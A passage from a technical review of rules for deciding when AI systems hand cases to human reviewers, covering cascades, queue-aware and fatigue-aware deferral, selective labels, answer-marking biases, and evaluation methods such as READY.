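Kiyani and colleagues compared their rule with letting the model decide when to ask for support, using three models on four tasks, including medical diagnosis and hard mathematics. They set $\alpha$ to the miss rate each model had when it decided alone. With a score learned from the text of the request, the rule led to fewer support requests than the model made alone in all 12 combinations of model and task. The model's own confidence was an unreliable score, and sometimes led to many more support requests than the model made alone. Datasets or a stronger model supplied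 the support, so the experiment doesn't show how people would cope with the requests, including the random ones.

### From a small model to a large one to a person

A system with several recipients needs several thresholds. *Cascaded Language Models for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* describes a cascade that runs from a small model to a large one to a person and has three thresholds. Fanconi and van der Schaar (2025) give the details in an earlier version of the same work, *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making*.

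After the small model answers, either model can judge the answer with a version of P(True). Checking an answer with the large model costs much less than having it write a new one. A statistical model fitted to 100 marked examples converts the result into a calibrated confidence and a measure of uncertainty about it. The system then applies these rules:

| Model | Confidence | Uncertainty | Action |
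|---|---|---|---|
| Small | High | Low | Send the answer |
| Small | Low | Low | Pass to the large model |
| Small | Any | High | Hand off to a person |
| Large | Not used | Low | Send the answer |
| Large | Not used | High | Hand off to a person |

The last two rows could cause problems. If uncertainty here means how imprecise the system's estimate of its chance of being right is, a large model with a well-measured 55% chance would still send its answer. An expected-cost rule would hand that case to a person unless reviews were very expensive.

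The thresholds should minimise

$$P(\text{error in an automatic answer})+\lambda_c\,\mathbb{E}[\text{computing cost}]+\lambda_a\,P(\text{hand-off})$$

where $\lambda_c$ and $\lambda_a$ are the prices of computing and of a hand-off, relative to an error. Nothing is charged for human mistakes, because the method treats the person's answer as correct.

The middle tier is worth using only if it settles enough cases. Suppose an error costs 10, a review costs 1 and a call to the large model costs 0.05. The small model has an 80% chance of being right, so sending its answer has an expected cost of 2. If the large model settles 70% of such cases with 97% accuracy and the rest go to a person, the expected cost is $0.05+0.7\times0.03\times10+0.3\times1=0.56$. If it settles only 5% of them, the expected cost is 1.015, slightly more than the cost of 1 for sending every case straight to a person.

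Fanconi and van der Schaar adjust the thresholds during use by gradient descent, but the objective they print for this contains a mistake. It replaces the first term with one minus the probability of a correct automatic answer, which counts every hand-off as an error, and then adds $\lambda_a$. A hand-off would therefore always add more to the objective than a wrong answer, and a system that minimised it would never hand off. Counting errors only among automatic answers would fix this.

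The adjustment also learns only from cases that reach a person, because it receives the right answer only for those. These are mostly difficult cases, so the thresholds could drift while errors in the automatically sent answers go undetected. Random checks like those of Kiyani and colleagues would help here too.

The published version reports that the cascade was more accurate and cheaper than a single model in most comparisons on five sets of general and medical questions. The questions were multiple-choice with known answers, so the results don't establish how accurate a cascade with real reviewers would be.

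A cascade can also have a statistical guarantee. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) applies the Clopper–Pearson bound to a system with two thresholds, which tries a second kind of automatic evaluation on uncertain cases before abstaining. The system accepted more cases than one with a single kind of evaluation, and its error rate stayed within the limit in every test. Extra thresholds require more data, but not prohibitively more. With 20 candidate values for each of three thresholds, there are 8,000 combinations to correct for. Supporting a 2% limit would then take about 590 accepted answers with no errors, compared with about 150 for one preset threshold.

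## Allowing for the reviewers' errors, time and workload

Most of the rules so far assume a reviewer who is always right and always available. Dropping either assumption changes the expected-cost threshold, $q-R/C$. Reviewers' mistakes lower $q$, and a backlog raises $R$ because each new case has to wait.

### A queue with limited room

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* includes the reviewers' backlog in its deferral rule. Its model divides time into rounds, with at most one new question in each. In the tests, a language model answers every question 20 times, and the share of answers that agree with the most common one sets the confidence level. Based only on this level and the length of the reviewers' queue, the system either sends the answer or adds the question to the queue, which has room for eight. In each round the reviewers finish one question with probability 0.35, so they can handle only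 about 35 questions per 100 rounds.

Each round costs

$$c_{\text{hold}}\,B+c_{\text{exp}}\,A+c_e\,(1-A)(1-Y)$$

where $B$ is the number of questions waiting, $A$ is 1 if the system hands off the new question, and $Y$ is 1 if the model's answer is right. In the tests an error costs 1, a review costs 0.25, and each waiting question costs 0.03 per round.

The best rule hands off when the expected cost of an error exceeds the marginal cost of adding to the queue:

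$$c_e(1-p)>M(B)$$

$M(B)$ is the review fee plus the expected increase in total future costs from adding one more question to the queue. The system calculates it by working backwards from the last round. The rule is the same as for an infallible reviewer, except that $M(B)$, which depends on the backlog, replaces the fixed price $R$. The paper proves that $M(B)$ never falls as the queue grows, so a longer queue can only lower the threshold or leave it unchanged.

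The last round can be worked out by hand. A question that joins $B$ others waits an average of $(B+1)/0.35-1$ further rounds, at 0.03 per round.

| Already waiting | Average wait, in rounds | Cost of waiting | Total cost of handing off | Threshold for $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| 7 | 21.9 | 0.66 | 0.91 | 0.09 |

An answer with a 60% chance of being right goes to a reviewer if no other questions are waiting, but straight to the user if three are waiting. If the reviewer were right only 95% of the time, every threshold in the table would fall by another 0.05.

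The bottom row shows a problem with using the rule as it stands. With seven questions waiting, the system sends an answer that has an estimated 90% chance of being wrong. This happens because the model allows only two options, answering or handing off, while a real system could also abstain or tell the user to expect a delay. The fixed triggers also have to override this calculation, because a long queue doesn't justify skipping a manager's approval.

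Accuracy depends heavily on the penalty for waiting. In a simulation with an error penalty of 2, raising the waiting penalty from 0.005 to 0.5 per round cut the share of questions handed off from 50% to 23%, and the accuracy of the whole system fell from 91% to 81%.

### Learning only from the cases that reach a person

The rule requires an estimate of how often the model is right at each confidence level. The system in *To Defer or Not to Defer?* starts with no labeled examples and builds this estimate from the reviews. But it learns the right answer only for questions it hands off, and only after a reviewer reaches them in the queue. Researchers call this selective labels.

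When the system gets labels only for the questions it hands off (selective labels), overestimating the model's accuracy is worse than underestimating it. Suppose the model is right 60% of the time at some confidence level, and the system should hand off questions when accuracy is below 69%. If the system estimates accuracy with a plain average of past reviews and the first answer reviewed is right, the estimate is 100%. The system then stops handing off questions at this level, so it gets no more labels for them and the estimate stays wrong. If the first answer had been wrong, the system would have kept handing off questions, and later reviews would have corrected the estimate.

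The remedy is to act on a pessimistic estimate of the model's accuracy. If the model was right in a share $\hat h$ of $n$ reviews, the system uses the lowest accuracy $h$ that satisfies

$$n\left[\hat h\ln\frac{\hat h}{h}+(1-\hat h)\ln\frac{1-\hat h}{1-h}\right]\le \ln T+\ln\ln T$$

where $T$ is the total number of rounds. The bracket measures how badly a true accuracy of $h$ would explain the results. With 100,000 rounds, ten right answers out of ten give an estimate of only 0.25. Forty out of forty give 0.71, and a hundred out of a hundred give 0.87. The system therefore keeps handing off questions at a new confidence level until it has seen about 40 right answers in a row, or a longer run with a few mistakes. A model that is right 60% of the time has almost no chance of producing such a run.

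The researchers tested this on GSM8K (school mathematics), NuminaMath (harder mathematics) and MedMCQA (medical exam questions). The table shows regret for the model Qwen3-4B over 100,000 questions. Regret is the extra loss compared with the best rule that knows every accuracy from the start, where one error counts as a loss of one.

| Rule | GSM8K | NuminaMath | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic estimate | 100 | 424 | 100 |
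| Pessimistic estimate, smaller safety margin | 35 | 108 | 40 |
| Plain average of past reviews | 426 | 1,057 | 2,237 |
| Share of agreeing answers used as $p$ | 256 | 232 | 2,579 |
| Smaller safety margin, ignoring the queue | 71 | 4,985 | 5,248 |

Using the share of agreeing answers as $p$ worked acceptably on mathematics, and on NuminaMath it beat the more cautious of the two pessimistic rules. It failed on MedMCQA, where agreement was a poor predictor of accuracy. Even when all 20 answers agreed, Qwen3-4B was right only 79% of the time.

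The plain average was risky mainly because its results varied so much. On NuminaMath with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, its regret ranged from 11 to 10,658 over 100 repeated runs. The runs that handed off the fewest questions did worst, as one would expect if lucky early reviews had cut off the feedback. A team that tried the plain average only once could easily have seen one of the good runs.

Ignoring the queue did no harm when the reviewers could finish a question every round. When they finished a question in only 20% of rounds, the rules that ignored the queue kept it full about half the time, and their regret on MedMCQA was more than 200 times that of the best rule.

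No people took part, and the paper assumes that reviewers are infallible. That assumption affects the learning as well as the threshold, because the system treats each reviewer's answer as the truth. If the model is right 90% of the time, the reviewer is right 95% of the time, and they never make the same mistake, their answers will match only about 86% of the time, so the system would underestimate the model and hand off too much. If they often make the same mistakes, it could overestimate the model. The paper also assumes that every question takes equally long to review, although questions that are hard for the model may well take people longer.

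### Reviewers who tire

A reviewer's accuracy can also change during the day. If an error costs 10 and a review costs 1, the threshold should drop from 0.85 to 0.70 when the reviewer's accuracy falls from 95% in the morning to 80% by late afternoon.

*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) extends the extra-class loss to such reviewers. The classifier stays fixed, but the "defer" score can change over time. One version learns a separate score for each position in a work session. The other uses a recurrent neural network, which retains information from earlier cases and takes as input whether the reviewer's last checked answer was right. When the system handles a case itself, it gets no new information about the reviewer, so the network keeps using the last available result.

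The evidence that people's performance drifts over time is mixed. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, whose specificity (the share of healthy scans they correctly cleared) fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. But Mou and colleagues found only 18 crowdworkers, out of 2,571 who each labelled 200 CIFAR-10 images, whose accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points between the first and second halves of the session. They built simulated reviewers from three of the 18.

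| Annotator's pattern | Ordinary deferral | Recurrent network | Gain with the annotator's actual answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly perfect, then a collapse | 90.4% | 93.7% | 3.8 points |
| A temporary lapse | 91.5% | 93.7% | 1.8 points |
| Improvement, then a late decline | 93.9% | 94.8% | 0.8 points |

The first two columns of figures come from simulated answers that followed each annotator's accuracy curve. For the last column, the researchers replayed the annotator's real answers in order. The gains were similar, though the smallest could be due to chance. But those real answers had also produced the accuracy curve used in training, so the test doesn't show whether someone who tired after 120 images on Monday would do the same on Tuesday.

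This matters because most of the gain came from knowing the curve in advance. Without feedback on the reviewer's recent answers, the network kept at least 89% of its advantage over ordinary deferral. Feedback helped more when the reviewer departed from the expected pattern, but it added at most about 0.6 points for the annotator whose accuracy collapsed.

For chest X-rays, Mou and colleagues took the shape of the drift from a study of 117,402 reports by trainee radiologists, which needed more correction as the day went on. When they scaled the drift to the accuracy of real radiologists, it was too small to change the deferral decisions, so they amplified it until simulated accuracy ranged from 50% to 100%. With the amplified drift, the system's average AUROC for detecting 14 findings rose from 0.792 to 0.836. I think the unamplified result is more informative for a hospital, because it suggests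 that ordinary fatigue may not justify a more complicated rule. A third test, on hate speech, used invented accuracy curves and showed a gain of about one percentage point.

In all these simulations, a reviewer's accuracy depends only on the position in the session, so they tire at the same rate whether the system sends them every case or almost none. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* instead makes accuracy depend on how much work the reviewer has done, which seems more realistic. Selective labels are a problem here too, because a system that stops sending cases to a tired reviewer can't detect when they have recovered. It has to send them an occasional case to check. Records of who makes mistakes, and when, could also be used to monitor staff. Mou and colleagues recommend using them only for deferral.

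### When only the hard cases arrive

A reviewer who never tires may still be less accurate on handed-off cases than on their work overall. Suppose a reviewer is right on 98% of easy cases and 75% of hard ones, and a fifth of all cases are hard. Their overall accuracy is 93%, which gives a threshold of 0.83 with the costs above. If the system hands off only hard cases, their accuracy on those cases is 75%, and the threshold should be 0.65. A team that measures $q$ on a random sample of work will therefore hand off too many cases.

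With several reviewers, the system can send each case to the one who is best at its particular difficulty. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (Bary, Macq and Petit, 2025) starts from a classifier that returns a set of plausible labels. If the set contains only one label, the system accepts it. Otherwise, it picks the reviewer who has been most accurate at telling those labels apart. For example, a dermatologist who confuses many rare conditions but reliably separates melanoma from ordinary moles would get the cases where those two labels remain.

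This method needs far fewer records than training a deferral rule. On a set of skin images, Bary and colleagues used 840 answers per reviewer, while the trained methods used 8,000. Their system was more accurate than all of the trained methods with two of the three classifiers tested. However, the reviewers were simulated, and the method can't account for people finding it harder to tell the same two labels apart in images that confuse the model.

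Selecting hard cases for people to review could also change how they work. They might slow down and take more care, or start to assume that the model is always wrong. The pilot by Strong and colleagues used only uncertain cases, so it couldn't compare people's accuracy on those cases with their accuracy on an ordinary mix.

### What the reviewer sees

The system can show a reviewer the case alone, or add the model's draft, its confidence or the reason for the hand-off. Experiments with people, several of which Nalisnick and colleagues review, have given mixed results on showing confidence. Vodrahalli and colleagues found that people tended to do better when the displayed confidence was skewed away from the calibrated value. Cao and colleagues found that showing a confidence score helped, but calibrating it made no difference. In a study by Bansal and colleagues, a better model made the team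 of person and model perform worse.

One explanation is that the reviewer knows things the model doesn't. Suppose a model gives 100 diagnoses with 70% confidence and 70 are right, so its confidence is calibrated. A doctor who knows the patients can split them into 50 whose history fits the diagnosis and 50 whose history doesn't. If the model is right for 95% of the first group and 45% of the second, its 70% confidence is too low for the first and too high for the second. Corvelo Benz and Gomez-Rodriguez therefore argue that the displayed confidence should be accurate at each level of the reviewer's own confidence, which requires measuring the reviewer's confidence too.

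A model's reasons and drafts can bias a reviewer more directly. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, warn that a model's rationale can anchor human judgement. They advise asking for the person's view before showing the rationale, but did not test this. Strong and colleagues used the same order in their pilot, but had no comparison group that saw the model's reasons first. Asking first loses most of the time a good draft would save, so it makes most sense where a mistake would do serious harm.

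A stricter form of help lets reviewers choose only from the model's set of plausible labels. Bary and colleagues cite work by Straitouri and colleagues in which people were more accurate with this restriction than when they could override the set. But if the set contains the right label 95% of the time, reviewers can be right at most 95% of the time. That figure is an average over all cases, and the rate may be lower for the hard ones that reach a person. With free text, there is no short list of answers to restrict reviewers to.

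### Choosing the advice as well as the reviewer

The same information can help one reviewer and be wasted on another. Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, therefore let the rule choose both who receives a case and what advice they get with it. The rule makes both choices from the original input, before it has seen the advice. For each pair of expert $j$ and source of advice $k$, it estimates

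$$\mathbb{E}[\text{loss of expert } j \text{ with advice } k]+\beta_j+\gamma_k$$

where $\beta_j$ is the expert's fee and $\gamma_k$ is the price of the advice. It then picks the cheapest pair, and "no advice" is always one of the options.

Suppose the advice is a patient's full record, which costs 0.03 to retrieve and read, and an error costs 1.

| Reviewer | Fee | Error rate alone | Error rate with the record | Total cost alone | Total cost with the record |
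|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist | 0.02 | 20% | 8% | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Specialist | 0.08 | 10% | 9% | 0.18 | 0.20 |

Without the record, the case should go to the specialist. With the record available, it should go to the generalist.

Training one score for the reviewer and another for the advice, then multiplying their losses, can give the wrong result. In an example from the paper, the first expert has a penalty of 0.10 without advice and 0.90 with it, and the second has a penalty of 0.20 either way. The best choice is the first expert without advice. But one natural version of the combined loss ranks experts by $2\sqrt{uv}$, where $u$ and $v$ are an expert's two penalties. This gives 0.60 for the first expert and 0.40 for the second, so the system picks the second because of a high-penalty option it would never use.

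The alternative in the paper uses one expert without advice as a reference. It estimates how often the reference is wrong, then estimates each pair's error rate separately for the cases the reference gets right and the cases it gets wrong. If the reference is wrong on 20% of cases, and a pair is wrong on 10% of the cases the reference gets right and 60% of those it gets wrong, the pair's overall error rate is $0.8\times0.1+0.2\times0.6=20\%$. The reference's result is available for every training case, so even cases with missing advice improve the estimates.

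Montreuil and colleagues tested this on fact-checking, where the advice was retrieved text, and on fraud detection, where it was extra information about a transaction. Their method had the lowest average loss at every penalty they set for using advice, but the margins were small. On fact-checking, for example, its loss was 0.576, against 0.584 for the standard alternative.

The experts were all models, which matters more than usual here because a model can judge the same case with and without advice as often as the researchers like, but a person who has read a draft can't forget it. A team with human reviewers could show the draft to a random half of them, or record each person's judgement before and after they see it. If drafts mislead people on some kinds of case, the estimated error rate for those cases would be higher with a draft than without one, and the rule would leave the draft out.

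### When the person and the model know different things

All of these rules end with one party's answer. In *To Ask or Not to Ask*, Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues (2025) argue that this can waste information. In their example, two yes-or-no facts determine which of four labels is right. The model sees only the first fact, perhaps from a patient's vital signs, and the doctor sees only the second, from talking to the patient. Each can rule out two labels but has to guess between the other two, so each is right half the time. Dividing the cases between them doesn't improve on that, but a model that receives both facts is always right.

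The 50% limit on accuracy applies only if the doctor guesses at random. If the doctor always assumed that the first fact was "no", the system could detect when that was true and hand off exactly those cases, which would raise accuracy to 75%. The objection still holds, because 75% is well short of 100%.

Pugnana and colleagues propose a second model that takes the person's input as well as the original case. Under their rule, the system requests that input when the second model's expected loss is lower than the first's by more than a threshold, which depends on how many requests the team can handle.

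Their test on real images supports the idea less strongly than the example does. They used about 4,400 chest X-rays, each read by at least three doctors, to test decisions about whether a patient was healthy. When the simulated expert gave only "healthy" or "not healthy", combining that answer with the model's prediction did no better than choosing between the two. When the expert instead gave the share of doctors who saw each of four conditions, accuracy was up to about 5% higher than with ordinary deferral, but this gain came when the system consulted the expert on 90% of cases. Some of the gain may also come from having more doctors, because the shares pooled the views of at least three, while the plain answer imitated a single doctor.

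Joint decisions usually take more of a person's time, because the person has to report what they know in a form the model can use. If a joint decision is right with probability $q'$ and costs $R'$, it is better than an ordinary hand-off when

$$q'-q>\frac{R'-R}{C}$$

If an error counts as much as 10 reviews and the joint decision adds the equivalent of half a review, accuracy has to rise by more than five percentage points to justify the addition. A gain that large is plausible when the doctor has spoken to the patient and the model hasn't, but much less likely when both are reading the same document.

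Overlapping information can even make the combined answer worse. Suppose a model gives pneumonia a probability of 70%, and a doctor also says pneumonia. If this doctor says so in 90% of pneumonia cases and 20% of others, the usual formula raises the probability to

$$\frac{0.7\times0.9}{0.7\times0.9+0.3\times0.2}=0.91$$

But if both relied on the same shadow in the X-ray, the formula counts that evidence twice. Nalisnick and colleagues tested this formula on 28,997 image labels from 145 people, who saw the same pictures as the model. The best-calibrated version of the model never produced the best combined prediction. Better calibration did improve the combination in a simulation where the model saw only an image of a skin lesion and the simulated human saw only the lesion's location and the patient's age and sex.

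In Pugnana and colleagues' joint decision system, the person supplies evidence and a model gives the final answer, which wouldn't satisfy a law that requires a human decision. The person could instead make the final decision using the model's answer as evidence, but this would bring back the risk of anchoring on that answer.

Asking the person about only part of a case may reduce the cost. Tan and colleagues divided the reviewing of scientific papers into ten aspects, such as originality and clarity. A language model assessed all ten, a person's views were added for a few, and a statistical model predicted the average score from the paper's reviewers. The value of asking about aspect $j$ is proportional to

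$$\beta_j^2\,\mathrm{Var}(H_j^{\perp})$$

where $H_j^{\perp}$ is the part of the human judgement that the model's assessments can't predict, and $\beta_j$ is how strongly that part affects the final score. A model that marks every paper two points too high needs no help if it ranks them as people do, because a simple correction removes the bias.

With GPT-5-mini's assessments and human views on three aspects, the average error was 0.475 points on a ten-point scale. It was 0.481 with human views on all ten aspects and no model, and about 0.70 with the model's assessments alone. The rule chose the same three aspects for every paper, so a fixed list would have done equally well: whether the evidence supports the claims, originality, and significance. Asking about the aspects where the model and the person seemed most likely to disagree did much worse.

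The human views came from published reviews that another language model had converted into scores. The same reviews supplied the final scores to predict. When Tan and colleagues used one reviewer's views to predict the other reviewers' scores, three aspects still gave 89–95% of the improvement from all ten. They don't claim this would save time, because a reviewer has to read most of the paper to judge even three aspects. Their rule never selected ethics, because so few reviews mentioned it that it had almost no effect on the scores. They recommend that organisations decide in advance which aspects a person must always check, whatever the rule selects.

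## Testing a hand-off rule

A signal, a threshold and a team of reviewers can each look good separately but work poorly together. Testing them together takes several steps, each with a problem that nobody has fully solved.

| Step | What the team does | What remains hard |
|---|---|---|
| Mark the answers | Decides which of the model's answers are right | The marking method and the signal can share a bias |
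| Choose a measure | Compares rules at a deferral rate the reviewers can handle | A single summary number can hide the difference that matters |
| Test the whole system | Sets the threshold on some cases and checks it on others | The result depends on how accurate the reviewers are |
| Judge individual hand-offs | Decides which ones were needed | Reasonable definitions disagree |
| Run a pilot | Has real reviewers handle real hand-offs | Simulations and old logs leave out how people and agents react |
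| Audit | Marks a random sample of unreviewed answers | Severe errors are too rare to show up |
| Retest | Repeats the test after a change | Users can change without anyone announcing it |

### Marking the answers

In most experiments, a program called a correctness function marks each answer by comparing it with a reference answer. This program makes mistakes. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) worked out how those mistakes affect AUROC.

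If the mistakes are unrelated to the uncertainty score, they pull every AUROC towards 0.5 but don't change which signal comes out ahead. Let $u$ be the share of answers marked right that really are right, and $v$ the share of answers marked wrong that really are wrong. Their formula then simplifies to

$$\text{measured AUROC}-\tfrac12=(u+v-1)\left(\text{true AUROC}-\tfrac12\right)$$

When $u$ and $v$ are both 0.9, a signal with a true AUROC of 0.80 appears to have 0.74, and one with 0.70 appears to have 0.66. The better signal still scores higher, given enough test cases.

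The ranking can change if the marking mistakes and the uncertainty score both depend on the same thing, such as answer length. Santilli and colleagues prove that an uncertainty score looks better than it is when the marking program tends to pass wrong answers scored as confident and fail right answers scored as uncertain.

Suppose the reference answer is "George V" and the program scores word overlap. The score is the harmonic mean of the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference and the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. The program accepts any score above 0.3, a cut-off taken from earlier work on semantic entropy. A correct 20-word sentence that names George V scores 0.18 and fails, because 18 of its words are not in the reference. The wrong answer "It was George IV" scores 0.33 and passes.

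Here are six answers to questions of this kind, with two possible signals for each. One is the number of words, on the theory that longer answers are less certain. The other is how much the model's answers disagree when it is asked the same question several times.

| Answer | Words | Disagreement | Truth | Program's mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.10 | right | right |
| 2 | 5 | 0.30 | right | right |
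| 3 | 20 | 0.20 | right | wrong |
| 4 | 4 | 0.80 | wrong | right |
| 5 | 12 | 0.60 | wrong | wrong |
| 6 | 15 | 0.25 | wrong | wrong |

Length has an AUROC of 0.56 when judged against the truth, barely better than chance, while disagreement has 0.89. The program's marks reverse that ranking, giving length 1.00 and disagreement 0.44, so a team that trusted the program would wrongly choose length as its signal.

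Something similar happens with real data. Santilli and colleagues tested eight uncertainty methods under seven correctness functions, using four question-answering datasets and four models with about 7 billion parameters each. The ranking of the methods changed with the correctness function. Counting the tokens or characters in an answer was competitive when answers were marked by word overlap or embeddings (numerical summaries of a text's meaning), but came last when a language model marked them.

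Santilli and colleagues had four people judge each of 450 answers from Qwen2.5-7B to find out which automatic methods of marking answers right or wrong could be trusted. Language-model judges agreed best with the people. Several of the other methods depended heavily on the cut-off between right and wrong, and the best cut-off varied between datasets. The researchers therefore recommend using a language model as the judge where possible.

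This advice is based on questions with single short answers, and the models had to reply in one brief sentence, so the results don't show how well a judge would mark a ten-page report. The human markers had instructions to ignore their own knowledge and decide only whether each answer meant the same as the reference, so their agreement with the judge shows that it can recognise a paraphrase but doesn't test whether it can spot an outdated reference.

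A judge can also share a bias with the signal. If the same model produces the confidence score and marks the answers, it may give a false claim high confidence and also mark it right. Two different models could still both give higher scores to answers written in an assured style. Santilli and colleagues raised these possibilities but did not measure them. Similarly, a probe trained on one program's marks can learn that program's mistakes and then score well when the same program marks the test.

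Santilli and colleagues advise checking any judge against human judgments before using it on a new task. For a hand-off rule, the team should check not only overall agreement but also whether the judge marks wrong answers as correct more often when the model is confident, since the rule will miss those errors.

### Choosing a measure

Even with perfect marks, AUROC can't tell a team which rule to use. Suppose a model answers 100 cases and gets 20 wrong, and two rules rank the cases from most to least doubtful:

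- Rule A puts 10 wrong answers first, then 40 right ones, the other 10 wrong ones, and the remaining 40 right ones.
- Rule B puts 20 right answers first, then all 20 wrong ones, then the other 60 right ones.

Rules A and B both have an AUROC of 0.75. Under rule A, half the wrong answers rank above every right answer, and the other half rank above 50% of the right answers. Under rule B, every wrong answer ranks above 75% of the right answers. In the table, the reviewer is always right, each error costs 10 and each review costs 1. Without reviews, the total cost would be 200.

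| | Errors caught by 10 reviews | Total cost | Errors caught by 40 reviews | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A | 10 | 110 | 10 | 140 |
| Rule B | 0 | 210 | 20 | 40 |
| Random deferral | 2 | 190 | 8 | 160 |
| Perfect rule | 10 | 110 | 20 | 40 |

Rule A is better for a team that can do 10 reviews, and rule B is better for one that can do 40. With 10 reviews, rule B does worse than deferring at random or even having no reviewers.

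The area under the whole deferral curve doesn't distinguish the rules either. With an infallible reviewer and the same model, it depends only on the average rank of the wrong answers, which is 30.5 for both rules. The curves do have different shapes. Rule A's rises at once and then stays flat for a long stretch, while rule B's is flat until the 20th review. AUROC is still useful for discarding weak signals early on. To choose between finished rules, a team should compare costs at the deferral rate it can sustain, and plot the curve on either side of that rate in case staffing changes.

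Comparing a hand-off rule with random deferral and with a perfect rule shows how much of the possible gain the rule achieves. If the reviewer makes mistakes, the perfect rule must avoid handing off cases that the model gets right and the reviewer gets wrong, so a team can calculate it only after marking both the model's and the reviewer's answers.

The deferral rate can also differ from what the team planned. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026), which studies small agents that pass difficult steps to a larger model, warns that a router can rank failures well and still exceed its budget if it is poorly calibrated. Suppose a rule defers every case with an estimated error risk above 20%. If every estimate is 1.5 times the true risk, the ranking and the AUROC are unchanged, but the rule defers every case with a true risk above about 13%. The team should therefore check how many cases the threshold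 sends to reviewers.

### Qualifying the whole system

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, describe a test for the model, the threshold and the reviewers together. READY (Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment) comes from Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers. Its central measure is the reliability of the combined system:

$$\text{reliability}=c\,a+(1-c)\,q$$

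where $c$ is the share of answers that the system sends without review, $a$ is the accuracy of those answers, and $q$ is the reviewers' accuracy on the rest.

The researchers tested 16 systems on 750 clinical audits. In each audit, an agent searches a patient's record to answer a question such as whether the patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It answers yes, no or one of two kinds of "indeterminate", and states its confidence as a percentage. The procedure is:

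1. Run the agent on every case, and record its answer, its confidence and whether the answer was right.
2. Split the cases at random into a development half and a held-out half, with 375 in each.
3. On the development half, find the confidence threshold that needs the fewest reviews while keeping reliability at least five percentage points above the target.
4. Fix that threshold, apply it to the held-out half, and calculate a 95% lower bound on reliability.
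5. Qualify the system only if the lower bound reaches the target.

The bound holds only for a threshold fixed in advance, so a team whose system fails can't retune the threshold on the same held-out cases and still rely on the bound. Across all the targets tested, 95% of the chosen thresholds qualified with the five-point margin and only 46% without it, because a threshold chosen for just reaching the target on one set of cases often fell short on the next.

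The table gives six of the results for a target of 76%. Accuracy alone comes from the development half and the other figures from the held-out half.

| System | Accuracy alone | Share reviewed | Estimated reliability | Lower bound | Lowest reviewer accuracy that suffices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% | 80.5% |
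| MiniMax-M3 | 66.4% | 33.9% | 80.9% | 77.7% | 85.1% |
| Qwen-3.7-Plus | 66.4% | 61.9% | 87.4% | 85.1% | 75.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% | none |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 76.0% |

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 are almost equally accurate on their own, but GPT-5.4 needs about a third more reviews. Sonnet's stated confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones better than GPT-5.4's does, with an AUROC of 0.681 against 0.601. On the held-out half, Sonnet sent 264 answers without review, and about 84% of them were right.

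A higher AUROC doesn't always mean fewer reviews. Qwen and MiniMax are equally accurate on their own, and Qwen has the higher AUROC (0.711 against 0.676), yet Qwen needs almost twice as many reviews. Many of its answers share the same confidence figure, so the threshold can only move in large jumps, and the first threshold that meets the target far exceeds it. Gemini 3.1 Pro, an extreme case, used only five different confidence figures, and no threshold short of reviewing everything met the target on the development half.

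GLM-5.2 shows why the lower bound is necessary. Its estimated reliability of 76.2% is above the target, but with 375 cases the true figure could easily be below it.

### The reviewer in READY

No clinician reviewed these cases. Chatrath and colleagues instead assume that reviewers are right 90% of the time, regardless of which system hands over the case or how hard it is. The gap between the two leading examples depends heavily on that number. The next table shows the share of cases each system would send to reviewers under different assumptions, with the target still at 76%.

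| Assumed reviewer accuracy | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 41.6% | 68.8% |
| 85% | 29.6% | 49.9% |
| 90% | 29.6% | 39.2% |
| 95% | 25.6% | 29.3% |
| 100% | 25.6% | 27.2% |

The ten-point difference almost disappears if reviewers never make mistakes, and grows to 27 points if they are less accurate. If reviewers were right on only 75% of the handed-off cases, which tend to be harder than their ordinary work, the Sonnet threshold in the first table would still qualify, but the GPT-5.4 threshold would not.

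The assumption that reviewers are right 90% of the time also caps reliability at 90% when reviewers do better than the model even on its most confident answers. To meet a target of 85%, every system had to send more than 90% of its cases to reviewers. The 76% target is only slightly above what the best models achieved alone, and a hospital might well want higher reliability.

The definition of success matters too. In 21.9% of the runs, the agent made a serious mistake in how it investigated the case, sometimes while still reaching the right answer. When Chatrath and colleagues counted those runs as failures, the average share of cases needing review rose from 53.0% to 69.8%. Sonnet 5 then needed 41.6% and GPT-5.4 needed 46.9%. (They write that this makes both systems undeployable, but in their own results both still qualify.)

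They also compared their rule with one that sends every "indeterminate" answer to a person and applies a confidence threshold to the rest. This alternative needed slightly fewer reviews on average (48.9% against 53.0%), although they had expected it to waste reviews. Indeterminate answers were right only 49% of the time, compared with 76% for plain yes-or-no answers. A team should therefore compare its rule with simple fixed triggers as well as random deferral.

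### Was the hand-off warranted?

System-wide reliability doesn't show which hand-offs were mistakes, and judging each one by whether the model's own answer was right makes good rules look wasteful. If an error costs $10 and an infallible review costs $1, the system should hand off a case that the model has an 80% chance of getting right, because leaving it to the model would cost $2 on average. The model's answer will be right in four out of five such cases. A manager who counts those four as false alarms will want to lower the confidence threshold for handing off, even though the rule is working as it should.

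*Act or Escalate?* judges each decision on what was known beforehand. Escalating counts as correct whenever the stated accuracy for that type of case is below the expected-cost threshold, even if the prediction turns out to be right. This works in an experiment that supplies the accuracy, but in practice a team has to group similar cases and estimate the accuracy of each group.

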